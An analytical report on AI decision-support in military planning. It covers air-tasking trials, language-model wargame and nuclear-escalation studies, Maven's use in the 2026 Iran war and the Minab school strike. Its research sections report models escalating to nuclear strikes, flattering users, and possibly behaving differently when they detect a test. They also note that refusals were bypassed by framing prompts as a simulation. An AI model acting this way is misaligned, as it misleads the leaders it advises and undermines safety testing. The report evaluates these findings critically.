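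The human participants faced harder conditions than in their normal jobs. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved other fields, such as electronic warfare and protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that people often forgot or misremembered the new information. The trial is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat stressed people at an unfamiliar problem, but much weaker evidence that it can beat experienced staff planning a familiar kind of operation.

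"Viable" also covers only part of what makes a plan workable. War on the Rocks explains that a viable plan is one that could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces, which is close to the second test. None of the accounts mentions testing the finished plans against an enemy that reacts. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. DASH 3 was therefore a weak test of the sensor error seen in DASH 2.

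First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the machine plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. That is compatible with the 97% score, because a feasible plan can still need work. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

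The Air Force has since tried to join some of those steps. In May 2026 an experiment called MASH linked tools from different suppliers to identify possible actions against a target, match weapons or other capabilities to those actions, and build courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice.

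The July 2026 trial could have settled this. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that laboratory software measured the crew's performance with and without the companies' tools. The Air Force therefore has the data for a fairer comparison, but the article gives no figures on how good the plans were.

### How much of the 72-hour air cycle could AI remove?

Planning a full day of air strikes is a much larger job than the tasks in any of these experiments. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined where decision-support tools could help in the US military's 72-hour air tasking cycle. Their proposals are projections, because the tools they describe don't exist.

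| Stage | Time | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Set guidance | 12 hours | Outside the scope of the study |
| Develop and rank targets | 24 hours | Keep one up-to-date target list in place of separate spreadsheets and slides |
| Choose weapons and allocate aircraft | 30 hours, starting halfway through the previous stage | Gather data on weapons, crews and fuel, and schedule the aircraft |
| Write the orders | 6 hours | Produce the documents, including versions that allies may see |
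| Wait for the first flights | 12 hours | Outside the scope of the study |

Ranking targets is slow partly because headquarters have to keep separate copies of the same files consistent. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another is still using yesterday's target list, aircraft may bomb the building. A shared database would prevent much of this delay and danger without sophisticated AI.

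Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see both allocation and the writing of orders as good candidates for automation. Allocation suits the scheduling methods that delivery companies use, and orders contain a lot of tedious detail in rigid formats.

They are much more cautious about using AI to choose weapons and plan individual missions, and think it is unlikely to do either reliably. The right weapon depends on what the commander wants to achieve as well as on the target. The commander may want to put a building out of use for a week, destroy it or destroy only its contents. The planner then has to consider possible civilian harm and the air defences on the way to the target.

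Planners also can't know exactly which aircraft and weapons will be available on the day. Flying units usually promise a set number of flights with a general-purpose weapon load, then plan the details of their own missions. If a target needs something special, planners at the air operations centre have to arrange it with the unit or give the target to another unit. AI could give both sides the information they need, but experienced people would still do the planning.

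DASH 2 doesn't clearly contradict this, even though its tools matched weapons to targets about as accurately as people did. The tools chose from a limited set of options in an unclassified exercise, and they made subtle mistakes that an experienced planner should catch. The trial suggests that software can produce a useful first list of weapons, but it doesn't show that a staff could send that list straight to aircrews.

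If allocation takes ten of the 30 hours in its stage, software that eliminated the time spent on ranking targets, allocation and writing orders would save roughly 28 hours. Target ranking would account for 12 of those hours, because half of that work already overlaps with the next stage, allocation for 10 and writing orders for 6. The cycle would still take 44 hours. Halving the time for those tasks is more realistic and would shorten the cycle to 58 hours. Any larger saving would have to come from setting guidance, choosing weapons or preparing the aircraft.

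The gain could be greater when priorities change late, as they did for General Franks in 2003. If the staff already knows the targets, planners may have chosen the weapons long before. Most of the remaining work is then reassigning aircraft and rewriting orders, the tasks that suit software best. Aircrews would still need time to prepare, but a staff might be able to change a couple of dozen targets for the next day without restarting the cycle.

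## Can language models give sound strategic advice?

Before a staff plans the strike on the launcher, a government has to decide whether to attack the port. The strike might protect the convoy, but it might also bring a neighbouring state into the war.

Advice on that decision is much harder to test than an operational plan. A staff gets its objective in an order, whereas ministers may disagree about what the war is for. The opponent can adapt for months, finding new allies as well as moving launchers. Feedback is also rare. A logistics staff soon learns whether its forecast was right, but a foreign minister may face only a few comparable crises in a career. Even then, analysts can score few of the outcomes, because nobody can rerun the crisis with the other decision. If the government holds back and the neighbour stays out, restraint may have worked, or the neighbour may never have intended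 to fight.

Researchers therefore put models into invented crises and record the models' choices. These records show how the models behave, but can't by themselves show that the advice is good.

### Escalation in the first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model play eight invented nations for 14 turns. They tested five models, ten times each in three scenarios, and scored every action from just below zero for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, and a defence ministry would be unlikely to buy such a model.

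Language models' tendency to escalate may be fairly easy to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated an earlier study's wargame with two simple, non-technical changes and reported substantially less escalation.

In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), teams drawn from 214 national-security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked directly for a team's actions or had the model write out the players' discussion first. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which suggests that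 it simulated particular kinds of leader poorly.

Models also gave different advice when researchers repeated a question. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested how much the meaning of five models' answers varied when they could respond in their own words. All five models' answers differed by much more than phrasing, and GPT-4's varied the most. Answers were more consistent when the question concerned a specific incident rather than the whole crisis, probably because there were fewer reasonable responses. Military staff might therefore get more consistent advice by asking narrower questions.

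All of these models are now several generations old.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most discussed recent experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

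On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the count covers every action ranked at or above a tactical strike, including threats to destroy cities. It also includes actions that the game randomly escalated to simulate accidents. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it deliberately.

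No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing, but the rules punished concessions. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. The models didn't have access to the numbers behind this rule, but they did have the results of earlier turns.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. One warned that backing down would make allies defect. Another said that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini chose all-out war in that scenario. A model that simply treated its briefing as accurate would look reckless in these results.

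GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against the other models, mostly because they exploited its restraint. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. If this pattern is real, a model could pass a safety test set in a slow crisis and behave quite differently in a fast one.

The evidence is only suggestive. With so few games, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 6% of the time. The deadline games also had different stories, some of them about national survival, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. The best evidence that the deadline itself mattered is a scenario about mining rights, in which GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons and won both of its games.

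### One model, three different answers

Two later experiments also included GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to see how much the design matters.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise an invented country on the last move of a strategy game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear launch would win the game at once with no retaliation. The prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. Each model faced three situations in four languages, 30 times each. In one situation, the country it advised was certain to win without launching.

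*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios based on research into real crises and arms control. In about half of them, the models chose how far to escalate from five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

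| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis of up to 40 turns | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of open-ended games and all deadline games |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game that a launch would win | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on situation and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a realistic crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

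These percentages measure different things, but the model was nominally the same, so gaps this large must come mostly from differences between the experiments. None of them is a good estimate of how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the scenario. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, it launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese but rose to 100% in French and Portuguese, so switching away from English isn't a general safeguard.

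Touchent attributes the Japanese effect mainly to the language a model reasons in. An English prompt produced launches in 93% of runs when it told Claude to reason in English and in 37% when it told Claude to reason in Japanese. This is good evidence that the language matters, but the same prompt produced launches in 40% of runs when it didn't specify a reasoning language. Adding the instruction to reason in English therefore had nearly as large an effect as switching the instruction from Japanese to English. A ministry that tested one version of a prompt and deployed another could get very different advice.

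### What the newest nuclear benchmark adds

Every model in the benchmark avoided nuclear use at least 98% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

All five runs of a model gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, that share was 42%. Varied answers can be reasonable when a decision is close, but someone who asks once sees only one of them. A staff could easily ask five times and show the commander how the answers split.

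Consistent advice is not necessarily restrained or sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, yet it recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. The models advised against a country pursuing its own nuclear weapons 99% of the time. This could be sound advice in every scenario, or the models could be applying a rule from training regardless of the circumstances.

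The limited answer choices also affected the results. GLM and Gemini chose "do not cooperate" on about 70% of the arms-control questions, where the only other option was "cooperate". When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as a diplomat might well do.

Advice also varied by country. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different forces and doctrines, and many of the answers on China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues note that calling such a difference a bias would require a neutral standard. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs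 with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) addresses this problem.

Differences between countries may not carry over from one benchmark to another. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), an earlier project led by the same researchers, found that models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. In the nuclear benchmark, the United States had the lowest rate of all. The questions and models both differed, so a buyer would need to test the exact model and type of question it planned to use.

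### Leaders, advisers and human wargames

A model told it's in a game has little reason to treat a nuclear launch as mass killing. Touchent told the models that they were in an academic simulation because several, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. This framing removed the refusals, which are themselves a kind of behaviour. But a model that detects a safety test may also be more careful than it would be in real use. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test transcripts from real ones.

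Playing a leader is also different from advising one. Payne's models were given characters to play, including a premier described as unpredictable and dramatic, so some of their bluster came from their instructions. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played. That is reasonable evidence that the models differ from each other, but the roles could still have made all of them more aggressive. An adviser would normally ask questions, set out several options and explain their risks, and the leader could reject them all. None of these experiments measured whether leaders made better or worse decisions after consulting a model.

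Most of these studies also lack a comparison with human players. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but no human player faced his rules and briefings. Other evidence on people's willingness to use nuclear weapons is mixed. Pauly's 2018 study of American wargames found that senior players were reluctant to use them. In a 2017 survey by Sagan and Valentino, nearly 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it would save 20,000 American troops.

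Human wargames have many of the same limits as these experiments. Players know that nobody will die, organisers choose the options, umpires decide what happens, and a game may run only once. That is a good reason not to hold experiments with models to an impossible standard. But organisers of human games often value the discussion more than the result, and few would treat one game as a forecast. The same caution applies to a model's choices, whether they look reckless or wise.

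### Has a specialist model reached near-expert quality?

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) claims that a model trained on military doctrine, campaign histories and think-tank reports can reason about long-term strategic problems with "near-human-expert quality". A panel of 47 senior officers gave the model's plans an average of 8.42 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for human plans and 6.73 for GPT-4's.

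The judges seem to have helped train the model they evaluated. The paper says 47 senior strategists annotated the training plans, and it lists the same ranks and average experience for them as for the judges. A model trained to match these officers' preferences would naturally score well with them. The paper also doesn't say whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

The forecasting test is no stronger. The model correctly predicted events 12 months after a decision 73.2% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the human experts. Over the 127 decisions in the test, that gap is about six correct answers, which could easily be chance. The decisions date from 1945 to 2020 and the model's training material runs to 2026, so the material may include the outcomes. The paper's term for these cases, "historical counterfactuals", is also inaccurate, because a counterfactual has no known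 outcome to score a forecast against.

Some of the technical figures are hard to believe. The training collection contains 2 billion tokens, or pieces of words, but the model reportedly processed 2.048 trillion, which is about 1,000 passes through the collection. After that much repetition, it should predict the training text far better than new text. Yet the paper reports the same result for both. The training loss of 1.87 corresponds to a perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, of e^1.87, or about 6.49, and the reported perplexity on text held back from training is also 6.49. The figures for the second model match in the same way.

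Imanov and colleagues report successful deployment on US classified networks, but they name no command that uses the model and have not released it or its classified training data. The evidence doesn't support the claim of near-expert quality. A convincing test would use questions about events that haven't happened yet, and outside judges would score the plans without knowing who or what wrote them.

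### Do models tell leaders what they want to hear?

Language models tend to agree too readily with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This is dangerous in an adviser, particularly for a leader whose staff already hesitates to object. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that a user who suggested a wrong answer could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 27%. When users questioned its correct answers, an early version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

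Newer models resist simple pressure better, but they can still be sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. Later that year Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in the study rated flattering answers as better and trusted them more.

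That last result matters for any headquarters that judges a tool by how much its users like it. Imanov and colleagues propose retraining their model every quarter on feedback that includes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could teach the model to agree with its users.

None of these studies tested commanders or ministers. Touchent's prompt told the models that their leadership expected them to win, which may have encouraged launches, but there was no version without that sentence for comparison. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by giving a model the same crisis three times, saying that the leader favours a strike, that the leader opposes it, or nothing about the leader's view. If the recommendation followed the leader's preference, the advice would do little more than make the leader more confident.

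### Uses that require less trust

Models can still help with strategy if people don't rely on them to choose one. The simplest use is to ask a model what a plan assumes and how each assumption could be wrong. The staff should ask without revealing which plan the commander prefers. This is worth doing because the staff can discard a weak objection in a minute and a good one might prevent a disaster.

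Payne's games suggest that models may be better at identifying dangers than at judging how likely they are. In one game, Claude noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but it predicted only a demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities, and won. A military staff would have been misled if it had asked Claude only for the most likely move, but a list of dangers would have given it a useful warning.

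A model can also play the enemy. It costs little to run and can play the same crisis a hundred times. But Lamparth and colleagues' test with simulated pacifists and sociopaths suggests that a model shouldn't be relied on to imitate a particular leader, at least until newer models pass a similar test. Using several different models would help, because a plan that works against GPT-5.2's restraint may fail against Gemini's sudden escalation. An expert on the real opponent should still judge which moves are plausible.

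Models can also suggest options that the staff has missed. Inconsistency is less of a problem here and can even help, since asking the same question five times may produce five different ideas. The results may be modest, however. In the benchmark, models that rejected the listed answers mostly combined them or added conditions, and rarely proposed anything entirely new. In arms control, though, a conditional offer could be the option that two governments can accept.

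## What did the 2026 Iran war show about use at scale?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The US air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, was apparently the first large American campaign in which staffs used Maven and language models throughout. The campaign is better evidence of heavy use than any trial, but nobody set the problems in advance or scored the answers. Most of what the public knows comes from officials who promote the software or from unnamed sources describing what went wrong.

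### What did Maven and Claude do?

Officials have confirmed in general terms that US forces used AI in the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command ran the campaign, said on 11 March that AI tools were helping his forces sift through data in seconds (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The next day, at a Palantir conference, Cameron Stanley said that Maven could identify the unit best placed to strike a target and generate courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

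The role of Claude, the language model inside Maven when the war began, is less certain. According to Klare, the combined system could list targets by type, rank them by importance and use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes of an attack. Klare's account covers what the software could do rather than how staffs used it in Iran. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This could mean that Claude found new sites in fresh intelligence or sorted sites that analysts had entered in a database years before. The Pentagon declined to give examples from the war, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*.

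### Counting targets and tokens

Officials and analysts mostly cite three figures as evidence of AI's contribution.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Targets that US forces struck on the first day | How many were already on file, and how many were correct |
| About 13,000 targets in 38 days | Targets that US forces struck up to early April | Weapons used per target, results, repeat strikes and mistakes |
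| 20 billion tokens a day | Text that language models processed at the peak | Average use, the number of users and the quality of the output |

The total of 13,000 targets comes from a White House statement of 8 April. It included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, together under 40% of the total. The White House and Stanley both said "targets", though some reports say "strikes". The two counts can differ because one target can take several missiles.

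The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day. If US forces hit 1,000 on the first day, they averaged about 320 a day over the other 37. The later rate is probably a better guide to how fast staffs could find and plan new targets, because they had weeks to prepare the first day's list. But that rate also depended on the weather, the supply of weapons and how many worthwhile targets Iran had left.

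The figure of about 20 billion tokens is a peak, although Breaking Defense's summary presents it as daily use. A Pentagon spokesperson said use reached that level "at one point" and that peak daily use had risen by 4,425%, which implies a previous peak of about 440 million tokens. Over a month, overall use of Maven rose much less, by 89% on classified networks and 38% on unclassified ones.

The spokesperson didn't define "use". If it means people or sessions, each one must have involved far more text than before. Agents could explain this, because an agent may reread the same documents at every step. Twenty billion tokens could come from 40 million questions of 500 tokens each, or from 4,000 agents that each take 50 steps and reread 100,000 tokens at every step.

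### Did Maven allow ten times as many strikes?

CSIS describes the 1,000 targets as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no baseline. A tenfold increase would mean US forces could previously hit only about 100 targets a day. David Deptula, who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, counted about 150 targets in its first 24 hours. For the 2003 invasion, the US Air Force recorded nearly 20,000 aim points in about a month, or more than 600 a day.

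An aim point is the exact spot a weapon should hit, and one target can have several. Most aim points in 2003 were Iraqi ground forces, which aircraft often found and attacked without a detailed plan for each one. So the 2003 figures aren't directly comparable with those from Iran, but they make a limit of 100 targets a day very hard to believe.

A tenfold gain is much more plausible for one part of the work, preparing lists of proposed targets. The best evidence is in Bloomberg's investigation of the Minab school strike, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that preparing these lists had taken hours in past conflicts, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. But if a target took ten hours of staff work in total, and two of those went on preparing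 the list, even software that did the list instantly would save only a fifth of the time.

The first day also depended on things that had little to do with planning software:

- **Preparation.** Israel sent a team to the Pentagon about three weeks before the attack, according to Fortune (2026). The White House's *CNN Is Lying to Undermine Operation Epic Fury's Crushing Success* (2026) claims that the military had planned for decades for Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz. The White House was rebutting criticism when it said this, but US staffs had certainly kept files on Iranian sites for years.
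- **Intelligence and surprise.** RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* describes American and Israeli "intelligence dominance". The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and an estimated 40 officials while talks on the nuclear programme were still under way.
- **Aircraft and missiles.** If an aircraft hits two targets per flight, 1,000 targets take 500 flights. Software can schedule those flights but can't supply the aircraft.
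- **Weak air defences.** Israel had destroyed many of Iran's air-defence systems in the 12-day war of June 2025, which made it easier to fly over the country.

The Pentagon has published nothing that separates Maven's contribution from these.

### The strike on the Minab school

Around 10:45 on the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg's investigation found that two US Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. As of October, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

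Other counts differ. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) cites Iranian state media reports of 168 children and 14 adults dead. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that Minab's prosecutor later gave a lower total of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. In Fox News's *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, an Iranian-American journalist said in March that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed the numbers. The conflict research group Airwars has since spent months documenting the dead by name and age, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren at more than 100. A total of about 150, most of them children, is well supported, though the exact number isn't settled.

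The building had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) reports that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. Satellite images also show that the watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field marked out and the walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as military when the agency passed the data to Central Command. According to Just Security, officers used that data to create coordinates for the strike without checking it against current imagery.

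One analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the correction never reached the people planning the strike.

Outdated data is the best-established cause. Anyone can check the changes to the building in commercial satellite images, and officials have told several news organisations that the military record was old. The Pentagon still hasn't confirmed this.

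A UN fact-finding mission gave a slightly different account in September, saying the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The Bloomberg account mentions only the site's classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but both accounts could be true. The mission concluded that US forces had failed to verify the target and acted recklessly, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

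### An investigation without a published report

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation on 13 March, led by a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. Cohen reports that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told him that the investigation was meant to replace that review.

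In October, senior officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have released it by early December, so the latest findings come from officials who described the investigation anonymously.

Those officials told Bloomberg that a series of smaller failures led to the strike. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to finalise targets. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the Minab site. Such a review wasn't compulsory, and it is unclear whether it would have stopped the strike. The officials also said that some Central Command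 staff had relied too much on AI.

Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

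Rechecking every target might not have taken long. If comparing a record with a recent image takes half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work, or ten hours for 50 analysts. Finding that many qualified people just before a war would be difficult, but the list could also have been shorter.

### How much did AI contribute to the mistake?

"AI was involved" could mean several things, and the evidence for each is different.

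| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| AI mistook the school for a military site | None. The military label came from an old intelligence record |
| AI recommended striking it on the first day | Unclear. The site went into Maven and became a recommended target, but officials haven't said whether software or people ranked it |
| Staff relied on Maven to catch outdated information | Officials involved in the investigation say so, but the report is unpublished |

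In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed human error. Klare repeats this, but also writes that the school had been added to an "AI-generated target list". He doesn't explain how the list was generated, and says it is unclear whether AI played a role.

The later finding of overreliance is compatible with human error. Bloomberg's sources said some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, though it isn't clear why they expected this. If Maven had no such function, it could have worked as designed while staff wrongly assumed it was checking the data. Palantir said that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

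Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that Maven's checks were weaker in February. But the feature could not have used the analyst's note from 2019 unless someone had also connected the system that held it.

The claim that staff waited for Maven to flag old data is also hard to reconcile with the claim that commanders bypassed existing warnings. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program or if only senior commanders saw them. Software logs could show who opened the record, what warnings appeared and whether an AI tool ranked the site. Without those logs, Maven's use across the campaign is not enough to show that its AI affected this decision, because staff can also use Maven just as a shared map and database.

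### Missiles ran down faster than factories could replace them

Faster planning doesn't produce more missiles. Cropsey and Peterfi, writing for the Hoover Institution, cite CSIS research that found US forces used more than a quarter of their pre-war JASSM air-launched cruise missiles and a third of their Tomahawks. By some estimates they also used most of their THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles. Replacing the most depleted stocks could take up to 64 months.

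If forces used a third of the Tomahawks in 38 days, the rest would last another 76 days at the same rate. A staff that planned twice as many Tomahawk strikes a day would halve that time. Interceptor use, however, depends mainly on how many missiles the enemy fires.

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned Donald Trump before the war that it could seriously deplete weapons stocks, according to a New York Times account in Raw Story's *Trump blanked clear warnings from military brass in rush to war*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in August the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force and several regional commanders warned Hegseth that prolonging large-scale operations was unsustainable and could weaken US forces' ability to deal with threats elsewhere.

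The 90-day munitions picture that Stanley wanted after the war would have to combine current stocks, expected deliveries and the weapons each plan would use. Suppose a command has 900 missiles and a plan fires 300 in the first week. The remaining 600 allow about seven a day for the other 83 days, and fewer if another command needs some of them.

A solver could find the mix of weapons that keeps enough missiles in reserve, but people would have to decide how large that reserve should be. Replacing many of these weapons takes far longer than ninety days, so the tool would mostly help commanders ration what they have. Deciding to buy more would require a forecast covering several years.

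### Can classified computing keep up?

Stanley said he worried more about computing capacity than about the enemy. "My biggest fear is, can we keep up?" he told a conference, and said the Pentagon was seeking more capacity at every level of classification. If classified use kept growing at 89% a month, it would be nearly seven times as high after three months. Growth that fast probably reflects the start of a war and wouldn't last, but even one such month could strain a system with little spare capacity.

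The Pentagon needs approved hardware on separate networks for secret work, and models that suppliers have adapted to run there, so it can't just rent more public computers. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying that the department had depended on one AI supplier for this work and couldn't quickly switch on others. That supplier was Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon over Claude's terms of use made the dependence more serious.

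Stanley described a fear about future demand, not a failure during the campaign. No public evidence shows that a computing shortage delayed a strike. The munitions shortage is much better documented.

### A weaker opponent close to US bases

The campaign shows that US staffs could use Maven heavily in a real war for more than five weeks. We can't tell how accurate they were, because the Pentagon hasn't published a count of wrong targets. Even at 99.9% accuracy, 13 of the 13,000 targets would have been wrong.

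The number of targets is also a poor measure of success. Bloomberg reports that planners wanted the first strikes to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, but Iran still attacked US bases. The Army's investigation called the opening barrage the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. US and partner forces intercepted most of it, but on 1 March an undetected drone killed six soldiers at a command post in Kuwait.

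A war with China would be harder in ways that the war with Iran could not test. US aircraft flew against Iran from well-established bases nearby, but Cropsey and Peterfi point out that the Pacific has fewer bases and far greater distances. Iran damaged important ports, and the Navy kept its ships fuelled by having tankers resupply its refuelling ships at sea. That is useful evidence about working around a damaged port, but China could attack many more bases and supply ships at once.

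China could also attack the satellites and communications that feed Maven. No public reports describe Iran cutting a US headquarters off from the system for long, so the campaign provides little evidence about how well a staff would plan if Maven's map were hours old, or how many people still know how to do the work without it. The Pentagon could test both by disconnecting a headquarters from Maven for two days in the middle of an exercise.

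## Why do these tools fail in use, and how can they be tested?

A planner's map may show a missile launcher where there is none for several reasons. The image-recognition software may have misread a truck in fog, or the record may be five years old. A language model may have made the launcher up, or the enemy may have built a plywood decoy. If the network has been down since morning, a real launcher may have driven away before the map could be updated. Better image recognition would help only with the misread truck, so testers have to check for each cause separately.

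### Conditions unlike the training data

Image recognition programs learn from examples and can fail badly on anything the examples didn't cover. The US Air Force found this with an experimental program for spotting missiles. The program first used data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right only about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article.

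More varied training data would help, but pictures of Chinese missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians. Developers therefore add artificial images, but these show only the angles and weather that someone thought to include.

An average can hide this weakness. According to Air Force Times, 2024 figures put Maven's accuracy at about 60% overall but below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. If Maven was 75% accurate in good conditions and 30% in bad ones, about a third of the test images would have come from bad conditions. If two-thirds of the images came from bad conditions, as they might in a winter campaign, the same software would average 45%.

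A tool that fails mainly in fog is more dangerous than one that always fails, because its users learn to trust it on clear days. Users notice when a tool always fails. Special operators in Somalia found Maven's first version so useless that they disconnected it, according to Lawfare.

Language models also do worse in some settings than others. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical problems based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 in open terrain and 0.80 in cities, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.85 to 0.64. Every model did better on wars between states than on insurgencies, which the researchers attribute to the amount of writing about conventional wars in the training data. That may be part of the reason, but cities and insurgencies are also harder for human planners.

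Three language models assigned the scores, and all three were also among the nine tested. Each judge finished first or second in its own category, so the rankings may be biased. The gap between desert and city is more reliable, because the same judges scored the same model in both.

### Old and missing records

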